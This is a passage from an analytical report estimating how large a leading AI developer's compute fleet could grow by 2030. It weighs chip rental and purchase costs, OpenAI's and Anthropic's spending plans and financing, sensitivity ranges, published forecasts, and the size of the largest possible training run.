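|---|---|---|---|
| H100, transactions | $2.74 | $2.74 | $1.2 trillion |
| H100, advertised | $3.53 | $3.53 | $1.5 trillion |
| B200 | $9.52 | $3.76 | $1.6 trillion |
| B300 | $10.85 | $4.29 | $1.9 trillion |

A large developer with long contracts would pay less than this, but contract prices are rising too. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said in November that customers were renewing multi-year Hopper rentals at up to twice the original price, and that B300 rents had risen more than 60% since the chip's launch, according to IT之家's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*. Nvidia benefits when people believe its chips hold their value, but independent price data also show large increases.

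The size of the increase is less clear. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that H100 rents rose 35% and H200 rents 160% between January and late October. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) uses the same data, from Ornn Data, but gives 54% and 143%. It also reports that H100 and B200 rents fell to about 23% below their January level in the first quarter, before demand picked up in the spring. Prices that move this much within a year mostly reflect shortages and surpluses, so the 2026 increase is weak evidence about rents in 2030.

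Hardware cost is a better guide to long-run rents, and it may fall more slowly than usual. Memory shortages have made some AI servers over 15% more expensive. A 15% increase would cut a year's improvement in price-performance from 1.3x to 1.13x. Nvidia has so far absorbed part of its higher costs, but it plans new prices for its 2028 fiscal year.

If the rent for one H100e starts at $2.74 an hour at the end of 2026 and then falls by the usual factor of 1.3 a year, it will reach 96 cents at the end of 2030. At that price, 50 million H100e would cost $420 billion a year to rent, and 20 million would cost about $170 billion.

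### Buying the fleet

Buying takes more money at the start. Three rough methods put the capital cost in 2026 at around $30,000 per H100e:

- AI capex, the world's capital spending on AI chips and data centres, was approaching an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Dividing that by shipments of about 30 million H100e gives $33,000. The true figure is probably a little lower, because spending for the whole year should be below $1 trillion.
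- A B300 system sells for about $600,000 outside China, according to a Financial Times report cited by IT之家. If this is the usual eight-GPU server, it costs $30,000 per H100e before the building and power supply.
- In July 2026, Nvidia was discussing a $250 billion guarantee and $350 billion of chip financing for OpenAI's 10 GW Ohio campus, as Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*, reports. Together these come to $60 billion per gigawatt, or $26,000 per H100e with chips like Rubin. If cooling and other overhead use 2 of the 10 GW, the cost is $33,000.

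The Ohio figure is the weakest, because the companies later agreed on different terms and a guarantee isn't a construction budget. Dean expected a lower total cost of ownership, $20,000 per H100e in 2026 and $15,000 in 2027.

The next table starts from the same 1.74 million H100e and adds up the cost of all the chips and data centres bought from 2026 to 2030. It leaves out electricity, staff and interest.

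| Fleet at the end of 2030 | Cost at a constant $30,000 per H100e | Cost if the price falls 1.3x a year | Part of the lower cost due in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million H100e | $550 billion | $270 billion | $80 billion |
| 50 million H100e | $1.45 trillion | $670 billion | $260 billion |

At $2 an hour, an owner would earn back $30,000 in about 20 months, not counting electricity and staff. At the B300's late-November rental price, it would take less than 10 months. Such returns encourage companies to build more, which should eventually bring rents down, but new memory lines, fabs and grid connections take years.

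### What OpenAI and Anthropic plan to spend

OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. The Financial Times later found a figure of $856 billion for 2026 to 2030 in a July presentation (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The February figure covered compute and the July figure covered "compute and infrastructure", so part of the increase may come from the change in definition. In December, the Wall Street Journal put the bill at around $750 billion through the end of the decade, according to Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a blog post hostile to OpenAI.

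None of these reports gives OpenAI's budget for 2030 alone, so the table assumes that spending grows at a constant rate from the $50 billion planned for 2026. It shows the average fleet OpenAI could rent with the resulting 2030 budget.

| Total for 2026 to 2030 | Spending in 2030 | Fleet at $2 per H100e-hour | Fleet if new contracts get 1.3x cheaper each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 billion | $220 billion | 13 million H100e | 33 million H100e |
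| $750 billion | $300 billion | 17 million H100e | 46 million H100e |
| $856 billion | $370 billion | 21 million H100e | 55 million H100e |

OpenAI's largest plan would therefore pay for about 50 million H100e only if compute keeps getting cheaper. At a constant $2, it would pay for about 20 million. If spending rises faster at first and then levels off, less would be left for 2030. This is likely, because the same presentation projects revenue of only $350 billion that year.

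The plan also depends on revenue growing nearly tenfold in four years, from about $36 billion in 2026. Stan reports that OpenAI expects to spend $278 billion more cash than it brings in from 2026 to 2030. That is far less than its compute bill, so customers would have to pay for most of the compute. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) cites a report by The Information that the company expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, with revenue of $105 billion in 2027.

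Anthropic's figures are more reliable because they come from its stock-market prospectus. US rules require an auditor to check the annual accounts in a prospectus, though not the quarterly ones. The prospectus showed revenue of $16.3 billion and compute and infrastructure costs of $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). The Indian Express calculated in *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) that compute had fallen from 201% of revenue to 55% in a year. Based on the revenue given in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), the share rose to nearly 60% in the third quarter, when Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute.

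OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from executives, investor documents and the press. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) gives OpenAI's 2025 revenue, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) gives the company's third-quarter results.

| Figure | Amount | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue in 2025 | $4.6 billion | annual accounts in its prospectus, audited |
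| Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | company filing, no audit required |
| Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of October | $81 billion | company filing, no audit required |
| OpenAI's revenue in 2025 | $13.1 billion | press report |
| OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | press reports of an investor presentation |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of September | about $50 billion | confirmed by its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar |
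| OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of November | about $50 billion | unnamed source in the Wall Street Journal |
| OpenAI's compute spending in 2026 | $50 billion | testimony by its president, Greg Brockman |
| OpenAI's compute plan through 2030 | $600 billion | given to investors by the company |
| The same plan in July | $856 billion | company presentation seen by the Financial Times |

The two companies account differently for sales through cloud partners, so their revenues aren't fully comparable (*OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*, 2026).

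If OpenAI reaches $350 billion of revenue in 2030 and spends 55% of it on compute, the share Anthropic spent in early 2026, its compute budget will be about $190 billion. That would rent 29 million H100e if prices fall as usual, or 11 million at $2 an hour. A developer would need $600 billion of revenue to cover a $330 billion bill with the same share, which is more than seven times Anthropic's annualised revenue for October. OpenAI's 2026 compute budget is well above its revenue, so a developer can spend much more than 55%, but only while investors cover the loss.

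### Epoch's argument about total spending

Epoch AI expects growth in the leading developers' computing power to slow to the world's rate once their shares stop rising, because speeding up the world's growth would cost too much. In 2026, AI capex was already approaching 1% of world output and used up most of the largest cloud companies' operating profits. For computing power to keep growing 4x a year, capex would have to more than double annually, and the usual rates of improvement in chips imply an even steeper rise. The table calculates annual capex growth by dividing 4 by the improvement in chips, and starts from $1 trillion in 2027, as in Epoch's example.

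| Improvement in price-performance | Capex growth needed for 4x compute | Capex in 2030 | Part of today's world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x a year | 3.1x a year | $29 trillion | a quarter |
| 1.49x a year | 2.7x a year | $19 trillion | a sixth |
| 2x a year | 2x a year | $8 trillion | 7% |

Even the last row assumes that chips improve far faster than they have in the past. Epoch concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated the economy. That seems right for growth of 4x a year, but reaching tens of millions of H100e would require much slower growth. A developer with 5 million H100e at the end of 2026 that grew 4x a year would have 1.3 billion four years later. It would need to grow only about 1.8x a year to reach 50 million, or 1.4x to reach 20 million.

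The spending required is correspondingly smaller. The next table starts from world shipments of 30 million H100e and capex of roughly $1 trillion in 2026, assuming that chips take one quarter to install and none retire.

| World capex after 2026 | Price-performance | Operational compute at the end of 2030 | Share needed for 20 million | Share needed for 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | no improvement | 160 million H100e | 12% | 31% |
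| Flat | 1.3x a year | 270 million H100e | 7% | 19% |
| Up 25% a year | 1.3x a year | 460 million H100e | 4% | 11% |

OpenAI's share at the end of 2025 was about 11%. If it keeps that share and chips improve at the usual rate, it could pass 20 million H100e even if world spending doesn't rise. To reach 50 million at the same share, that spending would have to rise to about $2.4 trillion in 2030, or 2% of today's world output. That increase would be slower than the recent growth in the largest cloud companies' capital spending, which was about 70% a year.

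### Who pays first

A developer that rents doesn't need the full purchase price. The cloud company buys the chips, often with borrowed money, and the developer's contract helps persuade lenders that rent will cover the repayments. To reach its 30 GW target, OpenAI would have to add about 28 GW, which would cost about $1.7 trillion at $60 billion per gigawatt. Its $856 billion plan is about half of that, partly because the data centres' owners would pay the construction costs and recover them over many years.

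Developers also raise money by selling shares. Anthropic sold stock to the public in November at $83 a share. The shares it sold itself, including extra shares sold after strong demand, raised about $91 billion before fees, judging from the totals in Anthropic (2026) and Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). It raised another $26 billion privately from investors including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon, which all sell it computing power or chips or supply companies that do. It already had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Together, these sums come to nearly $250 billion, which would pay for a fleet of 50 million for about one year at 54 cents an hour each.

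Anthropic has promised much more than that. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts its commitments at $441 billion, and a New York Times tally cited by The Indian Express puts them at $807 billion over the coming decade. TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* (2026) gives roughly $900 billion over several decades. Some of the agreements depend on conditions such as how much capacity suppliers deliver, so Anthropic may pay less than the larger totals.

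Other companies borrow against the chips themselves. SpaceX has a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease chips and servers, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported $36 billion deal in which a company created for the purpose would buy Google's TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom would protect some lenders if the TPUs lost too much value. As of June, no one had publicly confirmed that the deal had closed.

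Nvidia's support for the Ohio campus is similar, but it backs OpenAI's leases from SB Energy, the site's owner. Nvidia guarantees up to $105 billion for the first 4.25 GW, according to its regulatory filing, as reported in *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee* (Avcioglu, 2026). If OpenAI fails to pay, SB Energy can look for another tenant or sell the site, and Nvidia generally covers any shortfall below a guaranteed minimum. Nvidia can also take over the lease itself. OpenAI has agreed to repay Nvidia, but might be unable to if it went bankrupt.

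The guarantee helps SB Energy raise money for a tenant that lenders might otherwise consider too risky, and it can end early if OpenAI gets a satisfactory credit rating. It covers the land, power and building shells, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Backs OpenAI's Ohio Data Centre*, so someone still has to finance the chips. *Nvidia swaps credit support for exclusive chip sales* (Hess, 2026) reports that Nvidia becomes the campus's exclusive chip supplier in return for the guarantee.

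Nvidia has also made $32 billion of agreements with smaller cloud companies that give it part of their rental revenue above a guaranteed minimum, according to Tom's Hardware. It is working with six financial institutions on platforms intended to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors. Critics call such financing circular because a supplier helps its customers buy its own products. The money can still pay for real data centres, but the financing makes chip sales a weaker sign of what AI users will pay for.

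### If revenue or credit falls

A developer's existing contracts limit how quickly it can cut spending, so new orders fall first. A modest revenue shortfall can therefore cause a large drop in chip orders even while the developer's fleet keeps growing. Suppose a developer spends $50 billion a year on compute and plans to spend $100 billion the next year, but disappointing revenue limits it to $75 billion. Its total spending is 25% below plan, but at constant prices it adds only half the new capacity it planned, and its cloud providers need only half as many new chips.

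In November 2026, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter, according to the Wall Street Journal report cited by Freedom Bunker. To earn $105 billion in 2027, it would have to average more than twice that rate. Two flat months don't show that growth has ended, especially after a 50% rise in the third quarter, but they make it harder to persuade investors to fund the rest of the plan. Kress said that the price per token had dropped nearly 60% since May, so developers have to sell far more output to earn the same revenue, while also paying more to rent chips.

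Credit can also tighten before revenue falls. In October 2026, investors sold AI stocks because they were worried about debt and higher borrowing costs. Asianet Newsable reports that CoreWeave and Nebius, two cloud companies that borrow heavily, were among the hardest hit. If such companies pay more interest, they need higher rents to make a new data centre profitable. If lenders refuse to refinance their debts, the companies may have to cancel chip orders even if their existing GPUs are fully rented.

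Supplier guarantees can make a downturn worse. Nvidia would probably have to pay for the Ohio leases when OpenAI was failing, other tenants were scarce and Nvidia's own chip sales were falling. The $105 billion is less than two quarters of Nvidia's current profit, so it could afford the payment today. But Nvidia has also committed $390 billion to its suppliers, and it would have less money to support other customers.

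A downturn would reduce world chip shipments, but it could help a developer that still had cash. Nvidia might cut prices to sell the chips it had already ordered parts for, and cloud companies might cheaply rent out capacity that weaker rivals could no longer pay for.

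## Combining the parts into a projection for 2030

OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. A developer starting from a fleet of that size would have to double it every year to reach 50 million by the end of 2030. For any target:

annual growth = (target ÷ starting fleet)^(1 ÷ number of years)

The last column of the table starts a year later, from about 5 million H100e, roughly the middle of the estimates for OpenAI at the end of 2026.

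| Fleet at the end of 2030 | Annual growth from the end of 2025 | Annual growth from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million H100e | 1.6x | 1.4x |
| 50 million H100e | 2.0x | 1.8x |
| 100 million H100e | 2.25x | 2.1x |

All of these rates are slower than OpenAI's recent growth. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate it would pass 20 million H100e in autumn 2027 and 50 million in mid-2028. Uncertainty about the starting point changes the required growth rate only slightly. To reach 50 million by the end of 2030, OpenAI would need to grow 2.1x a year if it had 1.25 million H100e at the end of 2025, the bottom of Epoch's interval, or 1.9x a year if it had 2.19 million, the top.

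The quantities are more daunting than the growth rates. A developer that reaches 50 million H100e by doubling every year adds about 25 million in 2030 alone, more than all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

### Musk's target

SpaceXAI used about 615,000 H100e at the end of 2025, so its fleet would have to grow 2.4x a year to reach 50 million by the end of 2030. Musk promised in his post to reach that level within five years of July 2025, which would take growth of 2.7x a year. The fleet tripled in 2025 but probably grew only about 2.4x in 2026.

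Musk may also count the chips that SpaceX rents out. The two Colossus sites should have about 2.1 million H100e by early 2027, and the company would then need to grow its stock about 2.5x a year to reach 50 million by July 2030.

SpaceX's plan to have 13 GW by the end of 2027 would put it far ahead of that pace. If all the new chips were Rubins, the company would have about 28 million H100e, and growth of 1.3x a year would be enough from then on. But only 3.6 GW was under construction when SemiAnalysis examined the sites. If SpaceX opens only that capacity by the end of 2027, it will have about 10 million H100e and will need growth of 1.9x a year.

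### World compute multiplied by one developer's share

The next table multiplies the world's operational compute at the end of 2030 by one developer's share. In the first row, shipments stay at 30 million H100e a year after 2026. In the other two, shipments reach 70 million in 2027 and then grow 1.3x or 1.7x a year. All three rows assume that chips take one quarter to install and that owners retire none.

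| World operational compute | 10% share | 20% share | 30% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million (flat shipments) | 16 million | 32 million, passes 20 | 48 million, passes 20 |
| 440 million (1.3x after 2027) | 44 million, passes 20 | 88 million, passes 50 † | 132 million, passes 100 † |
| 680 million (1.7x after 2027) | 68 million, passes 50 † | 136 million, passes 100 † | 204 million, passes 100 † |

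A dagger marks a fleet that would exceed OpenAI's plans for both power and spending, which are the largest known plans of any developer. The 30 GW that OpenAI is targeting would run about 60 million H100e. Its largest spending plan implies $370 billion for 2030, which would rent about 55 million H100e if prices keep falling 1.3x a year. OpenAI could raise these plans.

The next table gives the approximate requirements for each target, assuming that the developer adds only Rubin-class chips after 2026.

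| Fleet at the end of 2030 | IT power | Compute bill in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million H100e | 12 GW | $150 billion |
| 50 million H100e | 25 GW | $330 billion |
| 100 million H100e | 47 GW | $610 billion |

A developer that spent 55% of its revenue on compute, as Anthropic did in early 2026, would need $1.1 trillion of revenue to pay for 100 million. The 68 million in the bottom row is much closer to feasible. It would take about 33 GW and $430 billion, and chips somewhat more efficient than Rubin could bring the power under 30 GW. The 204 million in the last cell would need over 90 GW, nearly as much as some banks expect all US AI data centres to have by 2030.

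The 48 million in the top row is within both limits but still unlikely. To reach it, one developer would have to take more than a third of the compute the world adds over four years, at a time when chip sales had stopped growing. Its 30% share is also above the 10 to 25% that seems reasonable for 2030.

The bottom row would be hard for the world as a whole to achieve. It requires around 300 GW of IT power and about $3.6 trillion of spending on chips and data centres in 2030, or 3% of today's world output. The spending figure assumes that the cost per H100e falls 1.3x a year from about $30,000 in 2026. The middle row requires roughly 200 GW and $1.6 trillion.

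### Which assumptions matter most

The baseline for comparing the assumptions is the middle world total of 440 million H100e and a developer share of 12%, close to OpenAI's at the end of 2025. The developer would then have 53 million H100e, which would draw about 26 GW and cost $350 billion in 2030. In the next table, one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Starting value | Values tested | Fleet in 2030 (H100e) | High ÷ low |
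|---|---|---|---|---|
| World shipments | 70 million in 2027, then 1.3x a year | flat at 30 million; 1.7x after 2027 | 19–82 million | 4.3 |
| Developer's share | 12% | 10%; 25% | 44–110 million | 2.5 |
| Computing power per watt of new chips | 2.3 million H100e per GW | 1.8 million; 2.3 million rising 1.26x a year | 43–75 million | 1.7 |
| Retirements | none | three-year life | 39–53 million | 1.4 |
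| Delays | one quarter from sale to use | developer's sites a year late; half a quarter from sale to use | 41–55 million | 1.3 |

Shipments have the largest effect because their growth compounds every year until 2030. Their low value is pessimistic, since Nvidia has already ordered most of the parts for much higher sales in 2027. If the industry ships 70 million H100e that year and sales then stop growing, the fleet is about 38 million. With that as the low case, the fleet ranges from 38 to 82 million depending on shipments, a factor of 2.2, and the developer's share becomes the most important assumption. Sales in 2027 will therefore remove much of the uncertainty about world supply.

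The row for computing power per watt assumes that electricity is the limit and holds the developer at 26 GW. If chips are the limit, more efficient ones reduce the electricity the fleet uses but do not enlarge the fleet. The upper value uses the 1.26x annual improvement in power efficiency that Dean takes from Epoch's data. If the developer installs the same amount of power each year from 2027 to 2030, that improvement adds about 22 million H100e.

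Delays would reduce computing power more for a developer that had planned to add most of its capacity in 2030. In the table, the developer adds about 5 GW every year, so a year's delay leaves it with 12 million fewer H100e. If its fleet grew by the same percentage every year instead, the delay would leave it with about 24 million fewer.

### Why the ranges can't simply be multiplied

Multiplying the lowest world total by a 10% share and the highest by 25% gives 16 to 170 million H100e. This range is right only if shipments and share are always low together or high together. If they were independent, both would rarely be at the same extreme, and the range would be narrower.

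As an illustration, suppose there is an 80% chance that the world total is between 160 and 680 million and an 80% chance that the share is between 10 and 25%. If both follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, then:

(width of result)² = (width for world)² + (width for share)² + 2 × correlation × width for world × width for share

Each width is the logarithm of the ratio of the high value to the low value. The correlation affects the range of the result but not its middle, which is 52 million H100e.

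| Correlation between world total and share | 80% range for the fleet (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 1 (always move together) | 16–170 million |
| 0.5 | 19–146 million |
| 0 (independent) | 22–123 million |
| −0.5 (tend to move in opposite directions) | 28–98 million |

Nobody has measured this correlation, and it could be positive or negative. Strong demand for frontier models would give the leading developers money to outbid others for chips and persuade chipmakers to expand. Epoch AI considers whether OpenAI and Anthropic could raise total chip production in this way. Tighter credit could reduce both the developers' buying power and chipmakers' expansion.

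But the world total can also rise because other customers are buying more, and then the leader's share falls. Nvidia's sales outside the largest cloud companies, for example, are growing fast. A developer with a fixed budget gains little compute from such a boom. If a downturn hurts its rivals more, its share could rise even as world shipments fall.

Power and money constrain the upper end of the range more than the lower end. The 123 million H100e in the row for independent factors would need about 56 GW, nearly twice OpenAI's target, while no similar constraint rules out a small fleet. A range of about 20 to 80 million H100e for the best-supplied developer, with 50 million near the middle, therefore seems more realistic than 16 to 170 million. Reaching 80 million would still require OpenAI to raise its power target by more than a quarter.

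### Published projections

Projections for 2030 differ partly because they count different things. Epoch's 2024 figure of 100 million H100e, for example, is for a single training run, and implies a fleet of 125 million if the run used 80% of it.

That figure is based only on the supply of chips. In the same study, Epoch AI expected power to become a limit first. Its central estimate was about 30 GW for AI data centres in the United States in 2030, of which one training run could use 8 GW. It concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would likely be possible, which would need almost 20 million H100e. So 20 million is closer to the study's overall forecast than 100 million. The power estimate now looks far too low, because OpenAI alone is aiming for 30 GW.

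Structure Research's *AI Data Centre Capacity Forecast to Reach 150 GW by 2030* (2026) projects that AI data centres worldwide will grow from 2.3 GW in July 2026 to 150 GW by 2030. The starting figure can't include all AI data centres, since OpenAI alone was using 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. The definition is probably narrower than Epoch's, which makes the 150 GW hard to compare with other forecasts.

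The other is the compute forecast for the *Europe 2031* scenario, which projects about 370 GW by 2031, up from about 30 GW at the start of 2026. Annual growth slows from about 2.2x to 1.25x, mainly because chipmakers can't get enough extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. The forecast draws heavily on the AI 2027 work, but its total is lower than the 435 GW by 2030 that AI 2027's publisher, the AI Futures Project, estimated in 2025.

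The *Europe 2031* forecast checks its total against the number of EUV machines. It assumes that about 700 will exist by 2031 and that between 2026 and 2031 they could make enough chips to draw 780 to 870 GW. If half of that capacity went to AI, the AI chips would draw 390 to 430 GW, slightly more than the forecast total. Limited supplies of memory or packaging could still keep production below that level.

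The starting figure of 30 GW probably includes cooling. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives over 10 GW for early January 2026. Fifteen million H100e at the H100's 700 watts each would draw 10.5 GW, so the 10 GW figure seems to cover only the chips. Epoch AI says a data centre typically draws roughly twice as much power as its chips, which would bring the total above 20 GW. With the 20 million H100e that Epoch now counts, the total would be close to 30 GW.

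If the *Europe 2031* total includes cooling, it would support roughly 470 to 600 million H100e at the end of 2030. The higher figure applies if "by 2031" means the start of that year. Both figures could be about a tenth lower, because the forecast gives China 15% of the world's capacity and Chinese chips provide much less compute per watt. The estimate is close to the 440 million in the middle row of the earlier table, although both depend on similar assumptions about chip supply.

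The last column of the next table gives one developer's fleet in 2030 under each projection. For the two world forecasts, this is an assumed 12% share of the world total.

| Projection | Date | What it counts | Figure | One developer in 2030 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | August 2024 | chips available for one training run in 2030 | 100 million H100e (20–400 million) | 125 million (25–500 million) |
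| Dean, for AI 2027 | April 2025 | a leading developer's fleet at the end of 2027 | 15–20 million H100e | 100–130 million |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | April 2025 | largest single system in 2030 | 2 million chips, $200 billion, 9 GW | about 20 million in one system |
| Musk | July 2025 | xAI's compute online within five years | 50 million H100e, precision unstated | 50 million |
| OpenAI | April 2026 | its capacity by 2030 | 30 GW | 44–60 million |
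| Structure Research | July 2026 | world AI data-centre capacity in 2030 | 150 GW | 25–34 million |
| *Europe 2031* | 2026 | world AI compute by 2031 | 370 GW | 56–72 million |

Dean's forecast stops in 2027, so his entry is an extrapolation. This assumes that the leader keeps its 15 to 20% share of the world's compute while the volume of chips grows 1.25x a year and their efficiency 1.35x. The world stock would then reach about 660 million H100e in 2030. The result is high mostly because of the assumed share, which OpenAI is unlikely to have even in 2027.

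Musk's and OpenAI's figures are goals. Companies have reasons to announce ambitious goals, such as reassuring investors or suppliers, and both companies have missed earlier dates. The other figures are estimates of what is possible or likely. Most of them rely on overlapping data about TSMC and Nvidia, so their agreement on tens of millions is weaker evidence than if the forecasters had worked independently.

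### How accurate AI 2027 has been so far

Dean's forecast is the easiest to check because it gives figures for every year. It projected 18 million H100e worldwide at the end of 2025 and 40 million at the end of 2026.

The first of these looked slightly too high in January 2026 when compared with an incomplete count, the more than 15 million H100e in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch's later figure is about 20 million.

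| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World shipments in 2025 | 11 million H100e | 13 million H100e |
| World stock at the end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million H100e |
| World shipments in 2026 | 25 million H100e | about 30 million H100e |
| World stock at the end of 2026 | 40 million H100e | about 50 million H100e |
| Leading developer's average fleet in 2025 | 1 million H100e | about 0.9 million H100e |
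| Leading developer's average fleet in 2026 | 4 million H100e | about 3 million H100e |
| Leading developer's compute spending in 2026 | $40 billion | $50 billion |
| Power per H100e at the end of 2025 | 750 W, including cooling | about 1,060 W, before cooling |

The figures for 2026 are still rough because the year's last quarter isn't over. The later estimate of the stock at the end of 2025 would be at least a million H100e larger if measured in Dean's unit, TPP, which gives more weight to the GB300.

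The forecast for 2025 was close partly because two errors offset each other. Dean put the stock at the end of 2024 at 8.5 million H100e, but it was about 7 million by Epoch's figures. He expected the stock to grow 2.1x in 2025, and it nearly tripled.

His starting point was high partly because of his estimate for chips that Nvidia didn't make. He estimated that Nvidia shipped 1.2 million H100e in 2023 and other companies 0.8 million. The quarterly estimates in Epoch AI's sales table add up to about 1.1 million for Nvidia and only 0.2 million for Google. The table doesn't cover Amazon, AMD or Huawei for 2023, but they probably can't account for the missing 0.6 million.

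In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project judged compute growth to be "mostly on pace", while progress on its quantitative measures overall was about 65% as fast as predicted. The possible exception was the compute used in the largest training run. The group was very unsure, but its best guess was that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

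Dean's errors partly offset one another in a projection of one developer's fleet. The world made more chips than he expected, but the leader got a smaller share, paid more and needed more power for each H100e. A forecast that extrapolated only his error in world production would overestimate the leader's fleet. Small errors in growth also compound, so underestimating the world's annual growth by 10% from the end of 2026 would make the 2030 total too low by nearly a third.

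### The largest training run on 20 million H100e

The amount of arithmetic in a training run is:

operations = H100e × operations per second per H100e × utilisation × seconds

With 20 million H100e, the H100's 8-bit speed of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, 40% utilisation and 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the total is:

20 million × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁹ operations

That total is nearly 7,000 times the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations that Epoch estimates for GPT-4. With 16-bit numbers, the H100 runs at half the speed and the total falls to 7 × 10²⁸. At 8-bit precision, the developer would need 146 days to reach the 2 × 10²⁹ operations that Epoch considered feasible in its study.

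Utilisation of 40% may be too high for some kinds of training. Dean uses 35% for pre-training, in which a model learns from large amounts of existing data, and 20% for post-training, which refines the model and often requires it to generate text. At 20%, the 100-day total would be 7 × 10²⁸ even with 8-bit numbers.

A developer would need far more than 20 million H100e in total to devote that many to one training run, because it also has to serve users and run experiments. According to Epoch, OpenAI used most of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and other research rather than final training runs.

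| Part of the fleet used for the run | Fleet needed | Source of the percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25 million H100e | Epoch's 2024 study |
| 40% | 50 million H100e | Dean, for all training runs in 2025 and 2026 |
| 20% | 100 million H100e | Dean, for all training runs in late 2027 |

Dean's percentages fall because he expects developers to give more of their compute to AI systems that do research. If he is right, even a developer with 50 million H100e might use only 10 million for training, which would perform 7 × 10²⁸ operations in 100 days.

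The chips would also have to work together. Rubin-class chips equivalent to 20 million H100s would draw nearly 9 GW, more than any one site is likely to have in 2030, so the run would probably span several campuses. Epoch estimated in a 2024 study that network links between data centres could support runs of 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ operations by then, so the links shouldn't prevent such a run.

Data may be a tighter limit. The study estimated that the available text, images and video would support training runs of between 6 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³² operations. The low end is less than half of what 20 million H100e could do in 100 days. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also name data and energy as possible bottlenecks for AI progress before 2030. A developer that ran short of data could still use the chips for experiments, serving users or generating synthetic training data.
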